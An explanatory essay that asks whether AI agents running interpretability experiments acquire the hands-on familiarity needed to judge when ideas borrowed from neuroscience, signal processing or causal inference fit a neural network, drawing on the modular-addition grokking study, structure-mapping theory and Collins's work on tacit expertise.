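# Whether AI agents that run interpretability experiments gain the familiarity needed to see which borrowed ideas fit

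## The question and the terms it uses

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns, but they do not choose what it learns, so researchers have to discover how the resulting very large set of numbers works. Several of the ideas they use came from older fields, chiefly neuroscience, signal processing and causal inference (the study of how to tell causes from correlations). A borrowed idea has structural fit when the relations it describes in its original field (the source) match relations among the parts of the network (the target), whether or not the two look alike on the surface.

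In the last few years, language models with access to a network's internals have started to run their own interpretability experiments. The question is whether running these experiments gives them the kind of familiarity with networks that lets a person see which borrowed ideas fit.

Suppose a researcher has spent six weeks with one small language model. Its single units, or neurons, are hard to make sense of. One neuron, for example, responds both to the word "blue" and to legal boilerplate. At first she blames her measurements, but after several hundred neurons she stops, and she remembers a neuroscience theory that the brain represents each image with a few active signals from a very large set. She sees that the theory also describes her network if each signal is spread across many neurons. Now suppose an AI agent has run a hundred experiments on the same model. Its training text almost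 certainly included the theory, and its stored results are much like hers. The question is whether running those experiments gave the agent the familiarity with the model that let her see that the theory fit.

She used hands-on familiarity, a practised ability to anticipate results, notice odd ones and know how a measurement can mislead. A person gains it by working with the thing itself. Some of it may be tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Researchers have made discoveries of this kind. For example, they found that a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, was using the waves of Fourier analysis.

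### The parts of a transformer

Most interpretability research now concerns transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the running list at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every part of a layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back to it. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

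$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has written to it. The final state is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can pick out one of them and ask what it did.

A component is a part of a model that researchers study as a unit. Attention heads are components that move information between positions. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the tokens before it and uses those weights to bring over information from them. A previous-token head, for instance, puts nearly all its weight on the token immediately before. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, and researchers have traced the recall of facts, such as facts about Paris, to these layers.

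A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one task. The standard example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C, because C followed B last time. In a two-layer transformer with only attention heads, two heads do this together. A previous-token head records at C's position that the token before it was B. An induction head at the second B then attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of C. Larger models use more components for the same task, and researchers have described those components less completely.

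Components are the parts of a network that engineers built, while features are parts that the network learned. The network's activity at any stage is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that represents a recognisable concept, such as the colour blue. The further the activity lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature influence what the model does, since a direction could track a concept that the model never uses. They warn that some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces, so "direction" is a working approximation.

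Researchers turned to features because so many neurons behave like the ones in the invented case. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network with $d$ dimensions of activity encodes many more than $d$ features by having them share dimensions, so any one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and neurons with mixed responses can arise without it.

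A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for pulling shared features apart. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activity $h$ as

$$h \approx Dz,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the candidate features and $z$ records how active each one is, with nearly all its entries at zero. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of $z$, which is what keeps most features silent. Researchers commonly ask for between two and sixteen times as many features as the activity has dimensions. One feature might respond to Python code that reads and writes files, and to little else. The method descends from the theory that the researcher remembered: neuroscientists proposed that brains represent information sparsely, and signal processing worked out how to write a signal as a sum of a few items from an oversized dictionary. An SAE can mislead, too.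 In a badly tuned one, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features may almost never activate, and some that look meaningful may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

### What the experiments measure

An experimenter can observe a network's internals or change them. In a causal intervention, the experimenter changes a component's activity and measures the effect on the output.

Activation patching is the most widely used intervention of this kind. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then repeats the first run with one component's output swapped for its output from the second. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". If $M$ is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the importance of a head is

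$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}).$$

If the preference is 3 in the original run and 1 after the swap, the head scores 2. The experimenter then has some reason to think the head carries information about who gave and who received. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because other components can perform the same function in parallel.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, to measure how much worse the model performs without it. For example, ablating the induction heads of a small attention-only model makes it worse at picking up patterns from earlier in the text.

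The logit lens reads a model's activity without changing it. It takes the residual stream partway through the network and applies the model's last step, which turns activity into scores for tokens. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Given A B C A B, a twelve-layer model might rank C among its top twenty candidates at layer 6 and first only at the end. The experimenter learns what information is recoverable from a layer, but not whether the model uses it. Middle layers may also store information in a form that the last step was not trained to read.

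In steering, the experimenter adds a feature's direction to the model's activity as it writes and watches how the text changes. To find a direction for refusal, researchers take the model's average activity on prompts it refuses and subtract its average activity on matched prompts it answers. Adding this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. That is evidence that the direction influences refusal, but adding it may also disturb other features, and the effect does not show how the model normally decides to refuse.

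### Three kinds of automated system

Each of these experiments can run without a person operating it, but systems vary a lot in how much they decide on their own.

A fixed pipeline is an algorithm that runs a set sequence of tests on a network and forms no hypotheses. One example is ACDC, which patches a network's connections one at a time and deletes those that make little difference. A one-shot explainer is a language model that receives fixed experimental results and writes an explanation in a single pass. An interpretability agent is a language model with tools that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on another model over several steps, as the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA) did in 2024.

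In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one system of each of the last two kinds, both on Claude Opus 4.1. Their one-shot explainer received the output of every tool on ten prompts, with the patching pairs drawn at random. Their agent started from a few precomputed results. In each round it read the latest evidence, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, for which it could write new prompts. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component.

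The literature uses the word "agent" more loosely than this report does. Barez and colleagues describe a pipeline in which an "Investigator Agent" reads texts that activate a feature and proposes what the feature means. Since it chooses no experiments, it counts here as a one-shot explainer. The distinction matters because only a system that chooses an experiment and then sees the result is doing anything like what the researcher did in her six weeks.

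### The claims at issue

Whether the agent has gained the familiarity she used, and whether that familiarity would help it, depends on five claims. The claims are separate enough that someone could think, for example, that agents gain familiarity during an investigation but lose all of it afterwards.

Seeing structural fit requires familiarity with the target. People who think written accounts of networks leave out the details that determine fit will accept this claim. It will be rejected by those who think fit is a comparison between two sets of relations, which anyone can make from good descriptions of both. For them, the agent's hundred experiments matter only as a source of descriptions.

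Another claim is that reading alone does not give this familiarity. If it did, a language model would have it from training, before working on any network. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts the claim for science in general, arguing that people acquire unwritten expertise by doing, so it never reaches the published texts from which models learn. It recommends that students run experiments even when a model has already predicted the outcome correctly. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on social science, likewise says that AI has a large amount of the published literature but none of a field's tacit knowledge. However, its examples, such as knowing which editor favours which kind of argument, concern the people in a field more than the things they study.

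Budding may disagree. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Budding's 2025 argument that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which depends on how a system's internal states are structured and how systematically they cause what it does. (Davies denied that neural networks qualify.) A model could in principle acquire this kind of tacit knowledge from text, but it amounts to less than knowing when a patching result looks wrong.

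The claim closest to the original question is that running experiments gives agents familiarity. Haklay and colleagues don't make this claim, but they liken their agent's cycle of hypothesis and test to a human researcher's, and a reader who thinks that cycle builds familiarity in people will be inclined to accept it. The sociologist Harry Collins would probably disagree. He has argued since 1990 that machines cannot hold the knowledge embedded in social practice. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, he and Thorne argued in 2026 that scientists judge which papers to take seriously by drawing on talk within small, closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently access. If recognising a good borrowed idea takes the same sort of judgement, running more experiments would not supply it. Barez and colleagues take the milder view that people contribute sanity checks, domain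 knowledge and scepticism that automated systems lack or handle poorly.

If agents do gain something from an investigation, they must keep it for it to help with the next network. The test is carry-over, an improvement in a later investigation caused by what the agent learned in an earlier one. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez, the survey's first author, can be read as supporting either view of whether agents can keep what they learn. He proposes an agent that learns "in-context over time", from the text in front of it and without changes to its own weights, which tools suit which corrections. But he also describes in-context learning as temporary and limited to a session, and the permanent changes he plans are to the model under study. People who expect written notes to carry knowledge between sessions will accept that agents can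 keep what they learn, while those who think the valuable part is tacit will doubt it, since notes hold only what somebody managed to write down.

The last claim is that familiarity does not take years. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* contradicts this, at least for social science, where it describes tacit knowledge as the product of years of conference conversations and rejected papers. The claim is easier to accept if experience is measured by how many experimental results a researcher has had to face, rather than by time, because an agent can get through weeks of a person's work in an afternoon.

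## What it means for a borrowed idea to fit a network

If a person can see that an idea fits a network without knowing the network well, an agent gains little from running a hundred experiments on it. Testing this requires an exact account of fit, because any two things share some relations. The standard account comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, whose *Structure-Mapping* (1983) defines an analogy as the claim that a structure of relations from one domain also holds in another.

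### Relations and systems of relations

Gentner's main example compares a hydrogen atom to the solar system. A description of the solar system contains objects (the sun, a planet), attributes that belong to a single object (the sun is yellow) and relations between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). To interpret the analogy, a listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, drops attributes such as the sun's color, and tries to carry over the relations.

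Listeners leave some relations behind too. "The sun is more massive than the planet" and "the sun is hotter than the planet" have the same form, but listeners carry over only the first. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle, according to which people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass belongs to such a system. The attraction between the two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them, and each body's acceleration is that force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body moves more. If the planet were heavier, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature isn't in these equations, so changing it would leave the rest of the system the same.

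In some comparisons, the two things share attributes but no relations, as when someone says that a sunflower looks like the sun. Gentner calls these mere-appearance matches and says they explain very little.

Her theory describes how people interpret an analogy. Mapping produces candidate inferences about the target, and these can be false even when the analogy maps well. The solar system maps richly onto the atom, for example, but electrons do not travel in planetary orbits. An idea borrowed for interpretability therefore fits a network only if its relations form a connected system that maps onto the network and measurements of the network confirm what the mapping predicts.

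Before any of this, somebody has to think of the analogy. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025), a review of the psychology for researchers who work on language models, separates retrieval from mapping. Retrieval is a search through everything a person knows, and the useful item may not resemble the problem on the surface. Whether the person finds it depends partly on how they stored it. Someone who remembers the solar system as a central force with things orbiting it is more likely to think of it when faced with an atom than someone who remembers it as a set of bodies under gravity.

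### A network that adds by rotation

The discovery about modular addition mentioned earlier shows what a good fit looks like in a network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly too. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and Nanda wanted to know what the network had learned.

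It had learned to treat addition as rotation. A smaller modulus makes the arithmetic easier to follow. With modulus 7, each number stands for a turn of that many sevenths of a circle. To add $a$ and $b$, make one turn and then the other. To test a candidate answer $c$, turn back by $c$ and see how close you are to the starting point:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{7}\right).$$

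The correct answer always has the highest score. For example, if $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the correct answer is $c = 1$. For $c = 1$, the net turn is seven sevenths, a full circle, and the score is 1. For $c = 2$, the turn stops one seventh short and the score is about 0.62. For $c = 4$, it ends almost opposite the starting point and the score is about −0.90.

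With modulus 113, however, the steps around the circle are so small that the best wrong answer scores only about 0.0015 below the right one. The network widens the gap by running the same calculation at several frequencies, where frequency $k$ multiplies every angle by $k$. In the example with modulus 7, adding the scores for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ gives the right answer a score of 2 and the closest wrong answers only about 0.40, because the second wave is low where the first is near its peak. The network that Nanda and his colleagues studied in most detail relied on five frequencies.

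To carry this out, the network needs the cosine and sine of an angle for the sum, and it begins with separate angles for $a$ and $b$. A school identity connects them. Writing $w$ for $2\pi k/113$,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The embedding, a table that turns each input token into a list of numbers, supplies the separate cosines and sines. The attention and MLP layers multiply them, and the output weights rotate the result back by $c$ and add up the frequencies.

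| Turning around a circle | The network |
|---|---|
| Each number has an angle | Each number's row in the embedding holds the cosine and sine of that angle |
| One turn follows another | The attention and MLP layers multiply the cosines and sines |
| A full turn leads back to the start | Sums that differ by 113 get the same scores |
| Turning back by $c$ shows how close $c$ is | The output weights for $c$ produce its score |

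The third row makes this a connected system. Adding angles on a circle includes wrapping around, so the network gets the remainder without a further step. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the circle with a slide rule, which adds numbers by laying lengths end to end along a line and may be the first device for addition that comes to mind. No relation on a straight line corresponds to taking a remainder, so a network that worked this way would need a separate operation to subtract 113.

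Measurements also support the mapping. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and when Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs with that sum, the error on the task fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly.

### How Nanda noticed

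The first clues came from plots. In a later talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) recalled that earlier researchers had plotted the embeddings of networks trained on this kind of task and found circles. Heat maps of single neurons across all pairs of inputs showed regular repeating patterns. Since the patterns looked periodic, he reasoned that he might as well apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and see what came out.

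The result was very sparse. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real presence in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. An untrained network doesn't show this sparsity, because random numbers stay spread out when rewritten as waves. The sparsity was therefore good evidence that the network itself was working with waves, and Nanda used these frequencies to decode the rest of the algorithm.

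Nanda said in a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that it took him a week and a half of staring at the weights to work out what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the account. The host, Daniel Filan, remarked that the method makes sense once you see it. Nanda agreed but said it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He added that it didn't take a unique flash of inspiration, because a researcher at DeepMind had independently come up with the same algorithm.

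In Gentner's terms, the cue that led him to Fourier analysis was close to a surface resemblance, since a wavy picture suggested the standard tool for waves. But nobody could have noticed the resemblance without plotting the network's activity, because the written description of the task mentions only whole numbers and remainders.

Knowing how transformers are built helped in a different way, by showing that a small network can produce the sines and cosines the algorithm needs. The network only has to store 113 values of each, and its embedding can store any values because it is a lookup table. Nanda told Filan that people who hear about the algorithm often suppose that a small network would struggle to compute sines and cosines. Somebody who knew trigonometry but not transformers might have thought of rotation and then wrongly dismissed it, a mistake that a textbook could have prevented.

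### Matches that fail and matches that hold in part

After this success, modular multiplication seemed like the natural next case. It uses the same numbers, and small transformers also learn and grok it. But when researchers applied the same Fourier transform to networks trained on multiplication, they found every frequency present and no sparse pattern, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of transform. The ordinary Fourier transform suits relations between numbers that addition preserves, but multiplication preserves different ones.

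The remedy is to relabel the numbers by exponent. With modulus 7, every number except zero is a power of 3, because $3^1$ to $3^6$ leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms and wrap around after 6. For example, 3 and 5 have exponents 1 and 5, which add up to 6, and $3^6$ leaves 1, the same remainder as 15. When the analyst orders the numbers by exponent and applies a Fourier transform, the embedding is sparse and the neurons fall into clean groups by frequency.

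So the original match failed because it relied on an attribute, the use of ordinary whole numbers with a remainder, rather than on the relation that the operation preserved. Rotation fit the multiplication network once somebody described the network's inputs differently. Petersen and colleagues call this rerepresentation, which means changing the description of the source or the target so that they match better. Three years earlier, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had described Fourier transforms as specific to modular addition, which now looks too narrow.

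A borrowed idea that fits one network may also fail to fit another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that small networks learn different mechanisms for modular addition when their training settings change. One-layer transformers used few frequencies, while comparable MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers. The paper argues that one more abstract algorithm underlies all of these mechanisms. Even if that is right, nobody could tell from the task alone which version a particular network had learned.

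Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that Elhage and colleagues connected to superposition in 2022, is a more successful import. Its central result is that a few measurements are enough to recover a long signal if most of the signal's entries are zero. For a network, the signal is the list of how active every feature is, and the measurements are the far fewer dimensions of the network's activity. Most entries should be zero because, as Nanda points out, a concept such as royalty is irrelevant to most text. The relations form a system here too. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another, but the interference does little harm if few are active at once, so the network can represent more features when each is rarely active.

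The mapping is incomplete, though. An engineer recovering a compressed signal can choose the measurements and then run a slow algorithm on them, while a network's next layer has to use the shared activity in a single step. The theory therefore suggests that packing is possible, but it doesn't establish how well a network can read the packed information.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic borrowed an idea from neuroscience to describe how a Claude model tracks the length of a line of text so that it can break the line at a fixed width. They found a family of features, each most active over one range of character counts, and compared them to place cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. The features track character counts rather than physical location, but in both cases the ranges overlap and run in order, so the mix of active units indicates a position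 more precisely than any single unit does.

### Experiments on people

These histories record only the ideas that somebody eventually had, but psychologists have tested how often people miss an available analogy. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave participants a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

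Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road to it will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so he splits up his army and has the groups arrive from all sides at once. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the small groups to the weak rays. Gick and Holyoak point out that the match is flawed, because a large army on one road would be destroyed, whereas a strong ray would itself do the destroying.

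*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) summarises the results of this work. About 10 per cent of people find the solution unaided, about 30 per cent find it after reading the story, and about 75 per cent find it if the experimenter also hints that the story may help. Pedone et al. (2001) give nearly the same numbers. The hint contains no information about tumours or rays, so the people it helped could already map the story onto the problem but had not thought of using it.

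Gentner and her colleagues then measured the two abilities separately. Participants read a large set of stories, then later read new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Some new stories resembled an old one in their characters and events, while others shared its pattern of causes but not its characters. Participants also rated how well conclusions drawn from one story in a pair would hold for the other. They gave higher ratings to pairs that shared a pattern of causes, but mostly recalled stories with similar characters and events. In a further experiment, participants could pick out the matching story from its relations, so they had not simply forgotten those relations.

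People in these experiments were thus much better at judging an analogy than at finding one. Gentner (2025) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy* that other researchers later disputed the early generalisations about retrieval, so it is uncertain how far the result extends.

Expertise seems to help people at least judge whether a borrowed idea fits. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser reported in 1981 that novices sorted physics problems by the objects in them, such as springs or ramps, while experts sorted them by the law needed to solve them. Gentner and colleagues describe a study in which Novick (1988) gave novice and expert mathematicians a set of problems that included misleading look-alikes and a less obvious true match. Both groups often thought of the look-alikes first, but the experts rejected them sooner.

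Neither study shows whether familiarity with the source or with the target made the difference in seeing fit. Novick's experts knew both equally well, since both were mathematics problems. When an idea is borrowed from another field, a person may know only one of the two. A neuroscientist, for example, may know sparse coding well but have never examined the inside of a transformer.

### Whether seeing fit requires familiarity with the target

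Gick and Holyoak's participants are evidence that people can map a borrowed idea onto a problem without experience of the field. Probably few of them had any experience of radiotherapy, yet most could map the fortress onto the tumour when prompted, with only a paragraph of description to work from. However, the experimenters had written that paragraph, and it set out most of the relations that mattered. The exception was that the story mentions many roads, but nothing in the puzzle says that rays can reach the tumour by many routes. Gick and Holyoak suppose that people have to infer this. They can do so because everyone knows that a body has more than one side. Few people have equivalent everyday knowledge of the inside of a transformer, and when Nanda began his work nobody had listed the relevant relations in his network, so finding them took up most of the job.

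In other cases the theory came first. Causal mediation analysis is a method for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as how much of a drug's effect on blood pressure comes from the weight that patients lose on it. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020. The change of prompt corresponds to the drug, a component to the weight loss, and the model's output to blood pressure. Activation patching follows the same logic. A person could see this fit from a diagram of a transformer, without having run one. In one respect the method suits networks better than medicine, because an experimenter can set a component's activity to any value, while a doctor cannot set a patient's weight and hold everything else constant.

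Experience with real networks did show where this fit fails. In the task with Mary and John, certain attention heads raise the probability of the correct name and others lower it. Nanda told AXRP that when researchers ablated some of the heads that raise it, some of the heads that lower it did so much less, which made up for part of the loss. An experimenter who judges a head's importance by the damage from removing it will therefore underestimate that importance. The wiring diagram doesn't show this compensation, because the network learned it.

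That difference partly explains why the histories differ. Causal mediation fits the order in which a network's components feed into one another, which engineers design and publish. Rotation fits something that training produced, which people could discover only by examining trained networks. Induction heads were also produced by training and found by examining networks. Nanda, who joined Anthropic after its researchers had discovered them, guesses that they were among the first circuits found partly because they are easy to see. On repeated text, an induction head's attention pattern forms a diagonal stripe.

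So the claim is too strong for ideas about a network's design and much more plausible for ideas about what the network has learned. Even for ideas about what it has learned, the cases show only that somebody needed measurements of the target network, which is less than the practised familiarity that the invented researcher built up in six weeks. The circles that helped Nanda were already in published plots, and a newcomer who knew Fourier analysis might have recognised them. Past success with similar networks can also mislead. Researchers studying multiplication networks used the transform that had worked for addition and found a dense spectrum, which made a simple algorithm look complicated.

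## What hands-on familiarity is, and how much of it reading can supply

A newcomer who is given the plots that helped Nanda has measurements of the network, but may still lack a sense of what the next experiment will show or whether to believe it. The invented researcher has that sense after six weeks. It consists of several abilities that an examiner could test separately, in a person or in an agent.

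### Four abilities and how to test them

Hands-on familiarity includes the ability to predict a result before seeing it. In the task with Mary and John, an examiner could name an attention head, ask how far the model's preference for "Mary" will fall when that head is patched, and compare the guess with the measured score. To show familiarity, the guesses must be more accurate than a crude rule such as always answering zero, because most heads probably contribute little to any one task.

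An examiner could test whether someone notices odd results by planting a fault, such as patching in the output of the wrong layer, and seeing whether the person objects. The test also needs to include correct results, or a person could pass by objecting to everything.

Familiarity also includes knowing how a measurement can mislead. A person who remembers that some attention heads make up for the loss of others would treat a small drop in performance after an ablation as inconclusive and run another test without a reminder. It also includes recognising a pattern from earlier work, such as the diagonal stripe of an induction head, in a network they have never examined.

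Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared language models with human experts on eight machine-learning research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used its computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem. But models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

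A model may score well on such tests without being familiar with the network. Language models memorize published findings, and Claude can recall at least one circuit from the literature, so the examiner should use a network that nobody has written about. General intelligence may also produce a good score, since a clever newcomer can often work out what patching a head ought to do. The examiner can separate intelligence from familiarity by comparing the same model's scores with and without experience of the network.

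Research taste, meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, also differs from familiarity. A person may know a network well and still spend years on a dull question about it. Jaffe and Sherburn also count designing experiments and interpreting their results as research taste, and these skills overlap with familiarity. Their benchmark sets the problem in advance, so it measures only these skills.

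### Why papers may not be enough

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, which he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but cannot say how. If noticing a wrong patching result is like this, no textbook can teach it, because nobody could explain in writing how to do it.

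Harry Collins looked for this kind of knowledge in laboratories. *The TEA Set* (1974) examines how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories and five North American ones. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was a considerable literature. They learned through visits, telephone calls and staff moving between laboratories. He later added that nobody succeeded when their only informant had not built a laser himself.

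Secrecy was part of the explanation. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the work but never enough for anyone else to do it. Visitors to a rival laboratory might get truthful answers but hear nothing about details they had not thought to ask about. Fuller papers would solve this problem, so failures caused by secrecy are weak evidence for tacit knowledge.

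Other details were missing because the builders did not know that they mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory recognised that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of an electrical part that everyone then thought was insignificant. He said that only his previous experience let him see this. Builders also thought some details mattered more than they did. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and a group that tried to follow them could not overcome the difficulties. Two other groups built working lasers without such precision. One filed the shapes roughly from templates, and the other used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

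In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a longer delay in a later case. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the measurement, succeeding in 1999. Collins attributes at least some of that delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

These cases apply only partly to interpretability. An experiment on a network runs in software, so anyone with the code and the network's weights can usually repeat it, including the settings that nobody thought important. There is no equivalent of an electrical part with unrecorded properties. But the scientist who spotted the inductance recognized which of many details explained the result, and having the code does not give a reader that ability.

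Interpretability researchers recommend learning by doing. Nanda advises newcomers to spend no more than about a month on the basics before starting their own small projects. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who led much of the early research on circuits, has described memorising how hundreds of neurons behave in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. He uses them as concrete cases for testing new ideas. He calls this familiarity "research intimacy" and distinguishes it from theoretical knowledge because it includes observations that nobody yet regards as important.

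Research intimacy would plausibly help someone judge a borrowed idea. A person who hears that a network might represent concepts sparsely can immediately check this against the few hundred neurons they know. But people can write down facts about neurons. Olah's example suggests that the literature omits much of what an experienced researcher knows, but it doesn't show that the literature must omit it. An agent with a complete catalogue of those neurons might be able to make the same check.

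### Learning a field from its conversation

Collins's own experience also became the main evidence for the other side. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and he found he could discuss the technical physics with them, although he had never built a detector or done the calculations. He and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise, in contrast to contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work.

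Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that an individual can acquire a community's understanding through language alone, although the community needs both practice and language to develop it. They claim that talk can teach someone to make technical judgements as good as those of a person who builds detectors, though it cannot teach anyone to build one. In its strongest form, their claim is that no test conducted purely in language could distinguish the best interactional experts, who learned the field only through language, from practitioners.

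In the best-known test of this, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions about the field, and Collins and a practising physicist each answered them. Nine gravitational-wave researchers then compared the answers. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist. According to a review in American Scientist, Collins still could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

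This evidence comes from one person answering a few questions, and Collins and Evans call their boldest claim a conjecture that may be wrong. They expected it to fail in experiments with blind people, who have heard sighted people talk all their lives without sharing the experience of seeing, but it did not. They also admit it is hard to show that someone who passes such a test learned only from language.

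Some of what Collins picked up resembles the ability to tell when a measurement may mislead. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, that noise measurements from a 40-metre prototype did not justify building four-kilometre detectors, because the large detectors needed more fundamental research first. But he had taken the argument from a dissatisfied LIGO physicist. The episode shows that he could follow and defend a doubt about a measurement, but not that he could have noticed the problem himself in new data.

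Collins (2016) argues in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that a person who reads the professional journals gains only "primary source knowledge". Such a reader can't tell, for instance, which papers specialists ignore, because those papers look like all the others. Interactional expertise requires long immersion in the specialists' conversation, so Collins would not conclude that a language model can learn interpretability by reading.

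Collins also denies that computers can have this immersion. The dispute began with Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had been almost totally disabled from birth but, by Sacks's account, spoke fluently. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat used her case to argue that a machine could learn language without a human body. Collins agreed that a human body was unnecessary but held that computers cannot become members of a society. According to Taber's review of a 2010 book by Collins, Collins's reason is that the most significant tacit knowledge belongs to societies, and individuals draw on it by taking part in them.

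One of Collins's supporting observations, made in 2016, was that fluent speech by computers was "a distant dream", but language models now routinely produce fluent language. He could reply that fluency does not make a model a member of a community. Even so, interpretability researchers have a fair amount of their discussions in public, on forums and in podcasts, so a model can read some of the kind of discussion that a newcomer to gravitational-wave physics would have had to attend conferences to hear.

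### Predicting experiments from text

A fluent speaker may pass Collins's test without being able to predict what a new experiment will show. Several studies have asked language models to make such predictions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of research ideas with a common goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 1,585 test pairs came from conference papers, and at least one idea in each pair appeared after the training data for their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

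General-purpose models scored close to 50 per cent, even when they could search earlier papers. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and let it search the literature, it scored 77 per cent. It also chose correctly about 64 per cent of the time on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen. (The scoring was strict. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that flipped a coin each time would have scored 25 per cent, so the untrained models may have been slightly better than they look.)

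Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, most of whom had published on the topic they judged. On 45 pairs, their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time and the trained system 64.4 per cent. Counting only the best-performing researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised the human score to 60 per cent. The system therefore led the majority vote by only seven pairs and the best individuals by two. This is better evidence that experienced researchers find the task hard than that the system outperforms the best of them.

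Practitioners in a different field have done no better. *A/B tests* compare two versions of a web page by showing them to different visitors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests predicted the outcomes of 50 of them and were right 48.5 per cent of the time. Their confident answers were no more accurate than the rest. They tended to agree with one another, which suggests that practice had given them shared but unreliable beliefs about what works. The appearance of a page may also contain too little information to predict the result.

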